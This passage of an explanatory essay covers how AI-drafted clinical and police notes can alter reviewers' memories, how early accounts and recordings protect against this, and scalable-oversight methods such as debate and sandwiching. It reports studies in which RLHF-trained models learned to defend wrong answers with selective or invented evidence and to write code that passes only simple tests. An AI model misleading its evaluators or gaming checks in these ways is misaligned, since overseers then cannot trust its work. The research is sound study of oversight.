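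With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of summaries. It also tested people immediately, when their memory of the article was fresh and they had had little time to confuse it with the summary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a misleading conversation is worse than a misleading summary, but weak evidence that summaries are safe. The difference could matter for AI tools that let the physician ask questions about the draft. If she asks whether the patient mentioned chest pain and the tool confidently repeats its error, the review becomes more like the chatbot experiments.

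### Do the experiments exaggerate the danger?

One objection to this research is that experimenters usually plant false details where memory is weakest. Loftus and colleagues call the traffic sign in their experiment a peripheral detail. Putnam and his co-authors conclude that the misinformation effect occurs mostly for details that are not particularly memorable. When people describe real events in their own words, as in the art-tour study, what they recall is usually right. Putnam warns in the Association for Psychological Science's *Detecting Misinformation Can Improve Memory Later On* against concluding that false memories of all sorts of events are easy to implant.

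This is a good reason not to expect a draft to change a physician's memory of the whole visit. She will not come to believe that she injected a man's knee just because a note says so. She may also be less likely to accept a false dose than a false statement about what the patient said, because she gave the dosing advice herself.

The reply is less reassuring about the errors that AI scribes make, because a wrong peripheral detail, such as a dose, can still be dangerous. Central details are not always safe either. Shah and Knott found that the misinformation effect followed the same course over time for central and peripheral details. In Sagana and colleagues' experiments, people caught a change to the push to the ground, a central part of the assault, 88% of the time after two days but only 52% after a month. The people on the art tour had read no false account of it, so their accuracy is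 a better reason to trust what the physician says before she reads the draft than what she says afterwards.

### Trusting the draft too much

A physician can also approve the halved dose while she still remembers the correct one, because she trusts the scribe and barely checks its work. Over-trust in automation means relying on a system more than its record justifies. A system that is usually right encourages over-trust, because most checks find no errors.

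Deferring to the draft can even look sensible. Suppose 99% of a draft's lines are correct, and the physician has a vague memory that is right 80% of the time. If the two conflict and one of them is right, the odds are:

$$\frac{\text{draft right, memory wrong}}{\text{draft wrong, memory right}}=\frac{0.99\times0.20}{0.01\times0.80}\approx 25$$

The draft is therefore right about 96% of the time when it disagrees with her memory. The odds would be even only if her memory were as reliable as the draft, at 99%. But if she always sides with the draft, she will never correct anything. The disagreement is still useful, because it raises the chance that the line is wrong from 1% to about 4%. For a dose, that justifies checking the prescription or the recording.

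This calculation assumes that her memory is independent of the draft. If reading the draft has already changed her memory to match it, she sees no conflict and has no reason to look anything up.

People who feel sure of what they saw may still trust an AI's account too much. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second robbery video and write a witness statement with the help of OpenAI's GPT. Among those who used GPT without special instructions, people who felt they understood the event more clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote. The study was small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether GPT made anyone's statement less accurate.

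Deference also accounts for part of the misinformation effect. Some people in these experiments may remember the stop sign but answer "yield" because they trust the account. Wiechert and colleagues gave people less reason to agree with the account by offering four answer options and letting them bet points according to their confidence. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Loftus and colleagues had also tested for deference by telling people that the questionnaire might have named the wrong sign, then asking which sign they had seen and which one it had named. Of 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two then answered both questions correctly.

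Over-trust and altered memory can both result in an unedited draft, like the 143 in the Davis pilot. The editing record is the same in both cases, and the physician's confidence may not help distinguish them either. In the first experiment by Tousignant and colleagues, people who had read a false account were more confident in their wrong answers than people who made the same mistakes without reading one.

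Soon after a physician signs a note with a known dose error, the hospital could ask her, without showing her the note, how many tablets she told the patient to take. If she gives the correct number, she remembered the dose but did not use that memory to check the note. She needs more time for the review, or a form that makes her confirm each dose separately. Feedback on errors she has missed might also lower her trust in the AI scribe to a realistic level.

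If reading an AI's draft note has changed a clinician's memory of a visit, telling her to read more carefully next time will probably do little good, because she may have had nothing left to compare the draft with. The hospital then needs evidence that the draft has not influenced, such as a recording or something she wrote down before she read it. Warning her afterwards can still help. Hartmut Blank and a colleague pooled 25 studies and found that telling people they had received misinformation cut its effect by more than half on average. But a warning only gives her a reason to doubt the note. To find out what she really said, someone would have to check the recording or ask the patient.

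## Protecting memory before the review: notes, early recall and recordings

The physician in the back-pain visit can protect part of her memory by writing it down before she opens the AI's draft. A full note would defeat the purpose of having a scribe, but she could type a few lines in under a minute: "Back pain, left side. Aspirin gave him hives. Paracetamol 500 mg, two tablets up to four times a day." Even if the draft then changes what she remembers, she can compare it with those lines item by item and check the recording if the two conflict.

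### A short account before the draft

In *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation*, Somers describes an experiment in which 21 pairs of people held a conversation and one person in each pair wrote an account of it straight afterwards. The accounts contained 24% of the conversation's idea units and were 91% accurate. A week later, the writers recalled 18% of the idea units and their partners recalled 13%, with about equal accuracy.

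The writers recalled 46% of the ideas they had written down and 9% of the others. Much of that gap probably existed before they wrote anything, since people write down what they remember best. The modest difference between 18% and 13% is a fairer measure of how much writing helped their memory.

The written account itself is worth more. A week later, a writer who has it in front of her can use everything in it, plus whatever she still remembers of the rest:

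$$0.24 + 0.76 \times 0.09 \approx 0.31$$

That is about 31% of the conversation, more than twice what the partner could recall.

Both partners accurately recalled the same idea only 4.7% of the time. Between them they recalled roughly 26% of the conversation (18 + 13 − 4.7), which supports asking both the physician and the patient to check a note. Such low recall also makes a patient's failure to remember a remark weak evidence that the physician never made it.

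A fresh account can still be wrong. In the previous section's example, where 99% of a draft's lines were correct, a line that conflicted with a vague memory had about a 4% chance of being wrong. If the physician's written lines are right 91% of the time, the chance is higher:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.91}{0.01\times0.91+0.99\times0.09}\approx 0.09$$

The draft is still more likely to be right, so she should look up the dose before she changes it. A 9% chance that the dose is wrong is enough reason to spend a minute checking.

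#### How much structure the account needs

Police research offers some guidance on getting more out of an early account. The Self-Administered Interview is a form for witnesses whom officers cannot interview soon. It asks them to think back to the setting and report everything they can, then prompts them for more about the people involved, a sketch of the scene, and details such as how good a view they had.

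*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview©*, by Horry, Hughes and colleagues, pooled between 15 and 19 comparisons for each result. In their first accounts, witnesses who used the interview form gave about 23 more correct details than those who simply described the event, but also about three more wrong ones. The share of correct details was about two percentage points lower. On these averages, about 87% of the extra details were correct. The extra details are worth having for a reviewer, because a wrong item on her list leads to one unnecessary check, while a missing item may mean she never notices an omission in the summary.

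Witnesses who had completed the form also gave about 11 more correct details in their second accounts than those who had not, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher. Two of the five researchers helped develop the form and own its copyright, though they give it away. The benefits were not significantly larger in studies by the developers than in studies by others.

In three comparisons where the other witnesses had also answered structured questions, the form's advantage in first accounts was small and could have been due to chance. This suggests that the prompts matter more than this particular form. A physician could describe the visit in her own words and then glance at a few headings, such as medicines and reactions, examination, and advice given.

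All the witnesses in this analysis filled in the form within an hour of the event. Horry and colleagues cite studies in which the form produced a smaller gain in correct details when witnesses filled it in 24 hours or more after the event. Lines written just before an evening review are therefore better than none, but they will contain less than lines written between patients.

Even a brief interview can help. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had 60 adults answer a short series of questions ten minutes after witnessing an event. Half answered a person and half a chatbot. Another 30 answered no questions at first. A week later, an interviewer questioned all 90 in depth:

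| Early account | Correct details a week later | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To a chatbot | 56.7 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 85.2% |

This chatbot asked simple questions and stored the answers, unlike the one in the previous section, which praised people for accepting false details. A scribe product could likewise ask the physician what she remembers and store her answers before showing her the draft.

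An early account is most useful for catching omissions. The physician has written down "aspirin gave him hives", so she can see that the draft lacks it. Her account also helps with the halved dose. It helps much less with an invented answer such as "denies chest pain". The accounts in the memorandum study left out about three quarters of the conversation, so most true statements in a draft will be missing from her notes too, and a statement's absence from them is weak evidence that it was invented. To catch invented answers, she would have to write down which symptoms she asked about.

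### When early recall backfires

Recalling an event can also make people more likely to accept false details about it afterwards. Psychologists call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, and it is the main objection to asking a reviewer what she remembers before she reads a draft.

In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017) showed 132 young adults a 42-minute episode of the television thriller *24*. One group then answered questions about 33 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant, while another group played Tetris. About 20 minutes after the episode, everyone read a synopsis that got 11 of the details wrong, for instance by replacing a hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag. In a memory test straight afterwards, people who had answered the early questions reported 34% of the false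 details, compared with 23% for those who had played Tetris.

This probably happened because the early questions showed people which details mattered. They then read those details in the synopsis more closely and learned them better, including the false ones. A third group, who also played Tetris, supports this explanation. Their synopsis had the same details underlined and the surrounding sentences in red, and they reported 33% of the false details.

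The researchers then repeated the experiment with 132 new people and 48 hours between the synopsis and the final test. The early questions no longer led people to report more false details, and people who had answered them gave correct answers 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the Tetris group. Thomas and colleagues think the false details came to mind less easily after two days, while practice in recalling the episode had made the original memory last.

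The delay does not always help. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Chan and Langley in which early questions still increased false answers after a week. That study used an audio account, which people could not slow down to examine. Thomas and colleagues suspect this explains the difference, but nobody has tested that directly.

A hospital couldn't get the benefit by making physicians wait two days before opening a draft, because the 48-hour delay came after people read the false account. A physician judges each line as she reads it, so her situation is closer to that of the people in the first experiment. The delayed result is more relevant to what she will remember if a pharmacist calls later in the week.

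#### Open accounts and specific questions

The risk seems to depend on how people recall the event. *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) reports an experiment with 89 students that compared early questions about the exact details a later account changed with early questions about related details. Students reported 37% of the false details after the exact questions, 32% after the related ones and 19% after no early questions. Even early questions that avoid the false details can therefore make people more likely to report them.

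Gordon and Thomas contrast this with studies in which people described the event more freely. In one, an early free account did not lead people to accept more false details. In another, people who had completed the Self-Administered Interview accepted fewer false details. The later analysis by Horry and colleagues also found that the form's benefit for correct details did not shrink reliably when witnesses met misleading information after completing it. This is a good reason for the physician to write a free account first and then use only broad headings, rather than answer a quiz about doses. However, the free-account studies differed from the others in several ways, and *Telling a good story* found that the effect of early testing also depended on how much context surrounded the false detail.

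The original memory usually seems to survive. Gordon and Thomas found that when people could give more than one answer on the final test, early questions had not made the true details harder to retrieve. The false detail had come to mind first. The people in these experiments took the final test from memory, but the physician can look at her own lines during the review. She can still read "two tablets" on the screen even if the draft makes her think of "one tablet" first.

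### Telling reviewers to expect errors

Warnings are another safeguard. In an earlier experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, a warning about the misleading account, with instructions to keep it separate from the event, removed the harm caused by early questions. With the warning, people who had answered those questions remembered the original event better than people who hadn't. The extra attention they gave to the false details may help if they know to look for errors.

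Warnings can also help after someone has seen misinformation, as the previous section noted. Higham, Blank and Luna, in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*, tested whether it matters how specific the warning is. They showed 48 students 15 slides of a staged murder, each followed by a written description with one false detail, such as a bungalow instead of a two-storey house. Just before the memory test, they warned everyone that some of the descriptions were inaccurate. For half of the students, the test also showed the 15 questions about falsely described details in red and the other 15 in green.

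Students with only the general warning still did worse on the questions about false details, and misinformation made them more confident in their wrong answers. Students who saw the colours did about as well on both kinds of question. The experiment shows that the general warning was not enough, but without an unwarned group it couldn't show whether the warning helped at all.

Noticing the contradictions helped a lot, but both groups noticed only 38% of them. When students given the general warning missed a contradiction, they did worse than if they had guessed. The specific warning reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, because a student warned about a particular question may still remember only the false answer.

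Higham and colleagues also review experiments in which people were warned before they read the false account, and conclude that such warnings work very well. A notice above every AI draft that it may contain mistakes is a warning of this kind. But people in an experiment typically see a warning once, while a physician with 21 patients sees it 21 times a day, mostly above notes that look fine. It probably loses some of its effect as a result.

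A hospital knows which kinds of statement are both risky and easy to get wrong, such as doses, drug reactions, symptoms the patient supposedly denied, and who said what. It could mark these in the draft, along with any lines that software such as CARE flags, and ask the physician to confirm each one. The marks won't match the errors exactly, because nobody knows in advance which lines are wrong.

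The marks should make clear that the line needs checking. In the television thriller experiment, underlining details in red sentences drew attention to them but gave no warning, and people adopted more of the false ones. Bolding a dose only to make it easy to find could have the same effect.

### Checking the draft against the list

Once the physician opens the draft, she could read it through and ask herself whether anything is missing, or check it for each line of her own notes. The best evidence for the second method comes from AI systems that check other systems' notes.

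*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, which was an omission, an addition or an alteration. Each judge read the transcript and scored both notes, and it was right if it gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the judges were right for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions.

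Changing the judge's task produced usable detection under the usual settings, but rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not. The method that was best at telling the two notes apart listed the important facts from the transcript without access to the note, then checked in a later step whether the note contained each fact.

The researchers also measured how much of the improvement came from the list of facts and how much from checking each fact separately. On one set of notes, a judge that gave a single overall score was right 57% of the time. When they gave it a list of facts but still asked for an overall score, it was right 63% of the time. When it judged each fact separately, it was right 79% of the time. The list alone accounted for 6 of the 22 percentage points gained.

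An overall score is poor at detecting a single omission because one missing fact barely changes it. Notes without a planted omission covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with one covered 92.9%. Someone rating completeness out of ten would probably give both a nine. A rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many faulty notes as the overall score did, at the same false alarm rate.

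This evidence from machines only suggests that people would benefit in the same way. The physicians who edited AI replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the judges' particular weakness. A physician also writes her list from memory, whereas the judges had the whole transcript. If she has forgotten the aspirin remark, checking the summary against her list won't bring it back. Still, the method takes little effort, and it gives her something to look for when nothing in the text prompts her.

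In the machine study, the list came from the event and not from the note, so the note could not influence it. The physician should write her lines first for the same reason. The judges did badly when a fact was missing from one part of the note but present in another. One method caught only 4 of 57 such omissions, and the critical-fact rule caught none. The physician should therefore check that the aspirin reaction appears under allergies, where a later prescriber will look, even if she has already found it in the patient's history.

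Hospitals could also run these AI checks, but the checks miss most omissions. Across the full set of test notes, the critical-fact rule flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without one. A single-prompt method flagged 36.9% and 6.2% of the same two groups. It cost about five cents a note, but its threshold failed on real notes from commercial scribes until the researchers reset it. The rule's flags are more useful to a busy reviewer because each one names the missing fact. She should see them only after she has written her own account, since a list of facts from software could also influence her memory.

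### Going back to the recording

A recording can recover details that everyone has forgotten, including the exact dose and the aspirin remark. Its main drawback is the time it takes to read the transcript. If people speak at about 150 words a minute, a 15-minute visit produces 2,250 words, which take about nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A physician who sees 21 patients a day would need more than three hours to read every transcript.

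A linked transcript makes checking quicker because the reviewer can click on a sentence in the note and see the passage behind it. For the paracetamol dose, the link should lead to the physician's own words, "take two". For "denies chest pain", there should be no passage, which tells the reviewer that the statement may be unsupported. Links can't help with the missing aspirin reaction, because the note has no sentence to click on. But if the physician remembered the reaction in her early account, she can search the transcript for "aspirin" and find it in seconds.

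It therefore makes sense to use the transcript for conflicts and high-risk lines, and to read it in full only for notes where an omission could do serious harm. If the transcript itself looks doubtful, she should listen to the audio. Speech recognition may have transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", and then the note and the transcript will agree but both be wrong.

She should write down what she remembers before she consults the recording, too. The recording is more reliable than the draft about what people said, but it can still displace her memory of what she saw and felt. In police work, whether to write first or consult the recording first has become a public dispute.

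### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, which dominates the US market for police body cameras, sells a program, Draft One, that drafts police reports. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), an American Civil Liberties Union white paper, describes how it worked at the time. The officer selected a recording, the software transcribed its audio, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the transcript into a first-person report. The officer then edited the report and swore that it was true. Officers in several New Jersey towns now rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026).

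Like the physician, the officer is reviewing a draft about events they witnessed, but the officer's draft is written as if it were their own memory. A sentence that begins "I heard" may be harder to keep separate from memory than one about "the patient".

The ACLU says officers should give their own account before they see any video or draft. Stanley argues that a body-camera recording and an officer's memory are two separate pieces of evidence. If the report is only an AI version of the recording, "you have one, plus a derivative summary of it" that can alter the officer's memory.

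In one of Stanley's examples, an officer searches someone without a legal reason, and the camera's microphone picks up a background remark that would have justified the search. The officer never heard the remark, but the AI includes it in the draft report. A dishonest officer could use it as an excuse, and an honest one might come to remember hearing it after reading the draft. A reviewer with the recording would find the remark there and pass the sentence as accurate. Only an account from before the officer read the draft could show that the remark played no part in the decision to search.

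Stanley accepts that officers' memories will miss things the camera captured, some of them obvious. That justifies letting officers add to their accounts after watching the video, as long as the department keeps both versions, but it doesn't justify showing them the video before they give their first account.

#### Review as the safeguard

Axon responds that the officer has to review the draft. The program leaves gaps with instructions to fill in missing details, so the officer can't just sign the first version. A department can also have it insert absurd sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers are reading. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies said they wouldn't use this feature.

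Even where a department uses planted errors to check that officers review AI-drafted reports, deleting an absurd one, such as a squirrel, shows only that the officer read the sentence. *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Cushing, 2026) describes an AI-drafted report in Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone could catch that error without having been at the scene. A fairer test of the officer's review would insert plausible errors, such as the wrong hand or a changed order of events, and remove them before filing.

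Saving time is the usual argument for AI drafts and against asking officers for a separate account. Cushing quotes the chief executive's suggestion that Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time. But Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department in which officers who used the program wrote reports no faster. That is only one trial of an early version, but if it is typical, departments are giving up an independent account without saving the time they hoped to save.

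Stanley (2026) has since also argued in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company that sells both report-writing software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. It could train its AI to leave out the equipment's failures. This argument about incentives is not evidence that any company has done so. An officer's own earlier account would make such an omission easier to notice.

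#### What California now requires

California's governor signed SB 524, a law on AI-drafted police reports, on 10 October 2025. Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* describes California as the first state to require officers to disclose that they used AI, although the digital-rights group EFF also mentions Utah as passing laws on these tools.

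A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the main requirements. The report must name each AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must also keep the first draft, which another Legislature analysis defines as the initial narrative produced by AI alone. A California State Senate press release adds that agencies must keep this draft for as long as they keep the final report, and must identify the video or audio used to create it.

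Keeping the first draft departs from earlier practice. An Axon executive had told prosecutors that "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design", because keeping it would give customers more material to disclose. With both versions, a defence lawyer can see which words came from the AI and which the officer changed. LegiList's *SB 524* notes that a draft other than the official report does not count as the officer's statement, so an officer who corrects an AI error has not contradicted himself.

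But the first draft shows what the AI wrote, not what the officer remembered before reading it. As with the unedited notes in the Davis pilot, an unchanged draft doesn't show whether the officer checked it, and neither does the signature. None of the provisions above requires officers to record their own memory first.

Police departments could fill that gap themselves. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains that the law requires each agency to adopt a policy on AI in reports. An agency could use that policy to adopt Stanley's suggested alternative, in which the officer dictates an account of the incident and software transcribes and tidies it. The department would keep the audio. The officer could then compare the account with the body-camera recording, and a court could hear what the officer remembered before the officer saw the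 video or an AI's version of it.

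## When no reviewer was there: oversight methods and their access to the truth

A police officer who dictates an account of an arrest has at least seen it, but a programmer who gives an AI agent a job in the evening and reads its report the next morning has seen none of the work. Because she has no memory of the work, she won't forget any of it if she waits another week to check the report.

AI researchers have studied this problem for about ten years under the name scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot fully check. The work may be too long, too technical, or done too quickly for anyone to follow. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

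Researchers testing an oversight method need to know the right answer, even if the people in the experiment don't. How far their results apply to a clinic visit or a police call depends on who knew the truth, when they used that knowledge, and whether it could have faded by then. In those settings, part of the truth exists only in someone's memory.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise novels. They split every book into short passages because feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People compared alternative summaries of the same input, and the model learned from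 their choices.

These people judged each summary only against the model's direct input. Above the lowest level, that input was a set of earlier summaries, so they could not notice when an earlier summary had dropped a fact. If each stage keeps 90% of the important facts, every summary looks fairly complete to the person checking it, but only 73% (0.9³) remain after three stages. A hospital has the same problem when someone checks a discharge summary against the daily notes. If the notes omit the aspirin reaction, the discharge summary can match them perfectly and still omit it.

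Short passages can also mislead. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A person who checked the summary against the same passage might well have approved it.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020 and had two people read each one. The readers wrote their own summaries and then rated the model's from 1 to 7. They gave significantly lower ratings than people had given to the individual stages. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and on average its summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

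These readers are the closest thing in this research to witness reviewers. They had read the whole book, and they wrote their own summary before rating the AI's, which is the order the previous section recommends to physicians. A reader who had forgotten a subplot might not notice that the AI's summary left it out. But she could go back to the book, which a physician can't do with an unrecorded visit.

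### Critiques written by AI

People can also ask an AI to point out flaws in a summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this with summaries of stories and articles of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. In some summaries, a writer had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw and recorded it. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they could also read up to eight AI-written critiques.

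The unaided figure is low for people with the source in hand. In the experiments described earlier, such people found about half or more of the omissions. Here, the reviewers could take as long as they wanted but were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed. The writers had also tried to hide the flaws.

AI critiques can also persuade people to accept objections that are wrong. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of reviewers' objections valid when the reviewers had AI help and 73% when they didn't, but reviewers with help made more objections. Based on the published averages, invalid objections rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The additional valid objections justify the additional invalid ones if someone can check each objection against the source, but the benefit is smaller if a physician has to rely on a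 fading memory.

Most of the AI's critiques concerned missing content, which the AI judges in the previous section tended to overlook. The critic could find these omissions because it had the original text. A critic with only the back-pain note could suggest that notes usually list drug reactions, but it couldn't detect that the hives had been left out.

In this experiment, the person who planted each flaw knew the truth and had written it down, so the knowledge could not fade, but nobody keeps such a record of a scribe's accidental errors.

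### Non-experts scored against experts

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI system does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the system without expert help, and experts then score the result. If their method works, people could later use it on tasks for which no experts exist.

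Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version in which people had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with or without a chatbot that had the full text. They got 49% right on their own and 77% with the chatbot, which scored at most 67% by itself. Earlier readers with no time limit had scored about 94%.

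These results come from only four people. The researchers left out a fifth who had scored 89% without help, since the design requires people who need the AI. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer.

On the story questions, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the chatbot for a quotation containing the answer and check it against the text. On a separate set of exam questions, some people asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, because an early false answer could influence them, much as a draft can influence a physician.

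The researchers used an answer key in place of the experts. For a clinic visit, the expert would be the physician or the patient. In Cotra's design, experts take part only at the end of each round, after the non-experts have finished. This delay doesn't affect an answer key, but a physician who scores the summaries three weeks after the visit will have forgotten most of the details she needs. A hospital running this experiment would have to collect her account within minutes of the visit, store it, and score the summaries against it later.

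### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Another method, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest side tends to win. Researchers usually compare this method, called debate, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

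The early results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with a story and a choice of two answers. Quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but arguments for each answer added nothing. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment, but debate still did not help.

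Debate did better when the judges could not read the story at all. In the experiments of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. They had the full story, while the judges saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software certified as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar design with AI debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

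| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Up to five minutes per judgment | 75% | Not tested | 72–73% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Certified quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | Certified quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
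| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | Verified quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate may help mainly by showing the relevant passages to a judge who can't see the rest of the text, which would explain why the first row conflicts with most of the others. Parrish's judges could read the story, and they saw relevant quotations whether or not they saw arguments. In Michael's human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, yet they were right 84% of the time.

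The two results with AI debaters also disagree. GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and as a dishonest adviser it fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The results probably differ mostly because Khan and colleagues used a newer model, had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and selected the most persuasive.

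*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat a single adviser overall. But when an article contained the answer, every judge, even the weakest, did best by reading it. On mathematics, logic and other questions without an article, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. A hospital that has the transcript should therefore give it to the reviewer before considering anything more elaborate.

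An ordinary AI summary is like a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In 52% of the mistakes Michael's judges made with a human adviser, the adviser argued for the wrong answer and left out key evidence from the story, and the judge failed to detect the omission and get the evidence. A second debater helps because it has a reason to supply what the first leaves out.

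The second debater needs a record to draw evidence from, though. Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. If two AI systems argue about whether the man with back pain denied having chest pain, and nobody recorded the visit, neither has anything to quote. The physician could settle the argument if she remembers the conversation, but then the answer would come from her memory and not from the debate.

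### Training a model on people's approval

Developers often use people's judgments to train a model as well as to approve or reject its work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters miss a certain kind of error, the model may learn to make it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories. Evaluators were given the story, the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF training and 65% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

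The three-minute limit applied only to the test. The feedback used to train the model on this task came from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, so extra time in training did not prevent the problem. But evaluators might have rejected more wrong answers if they had been given more time in the test.

The team found a similar effect in programming. Student programmers typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. The students then had ten minutes to check each program and could run it. Their error rate rose from 31% before the model's training to 46% afterwards. Some programs passed every test the students wrote but failed harder ones. The models were small and are now old, but the students' habits are probably still common.

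The result suggests a risk for AI scribes. Suppose a company trains its scribe to write notes that physicians sign without changes. A physician who reviews her notes in the evening will correct a strange sentence but may not notice a missing remark. The training would then reward notes that read well and leave out what she has forgotten. This is a prediction, and the experiment did not involve scribes. If it is right, reviewing notes soon after the visit would also improve future notes, because the company would learn from corrections that physicians made while they still remembered the visit.

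### Newer experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Results for the AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. An organisation therefore can't assume that an AI judge will gain as much from debate as a person would.

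A November experiment is more directly relevant to witnesses. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well AI models could persuade people of true and false claims. The models were equally persuasive with both when people had little confidence in their own answer, but relatively less successful with false claims when people were already confident of the truth.

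A physician who clearly remembers saying "two tablets" should therefore have some protection against being persuaded by an AI assistant that she said "one." That protection probably fades with her memory, because the people who watched the crime videos were much less confident after a week. High confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the persuasion experiment, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

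AI systems can also struggle to judge technical work. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of research plans that were identical except for one planted flaw and asked which was better. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the plans affected their answers. They tended to prefer detailed, conventional plans even when the detail contained the flaw. Real reviews are harder because the reviewer has no sound copy of the flawed plan to compare it with.

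Theoretical work has started to allow for human mistakes. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods assume that one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly, although experts often disagree about the hard parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on two rates that each user has to supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For someone who checks against memory, both rates depend on how much time has passed, so each would have to be given for a stated delay, such as "within an hour of the visit".

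These oversight methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### What replaces the text when the event was live

The experiments all assume, correctly in their case, that the truth is in a text or an answer key that somebody can read again. A science-fiction story is the same a year later, so researchers had no reason to study how the delay before a review affects its accuracy.

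The evidence also comes from a narrow range of material. Bowman, Parrish, Michael, Khan and Wen all used questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, most of them short stories. Kenton used it for one of nine tasks. Its correct answers come from several people who read each text without a time limit. Michael's debaters still rated about 10% of the questions as completely ambiguous, but anyone who disputes an answer can cite a passage from the text.

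For a live event, something else has to take the text's place:

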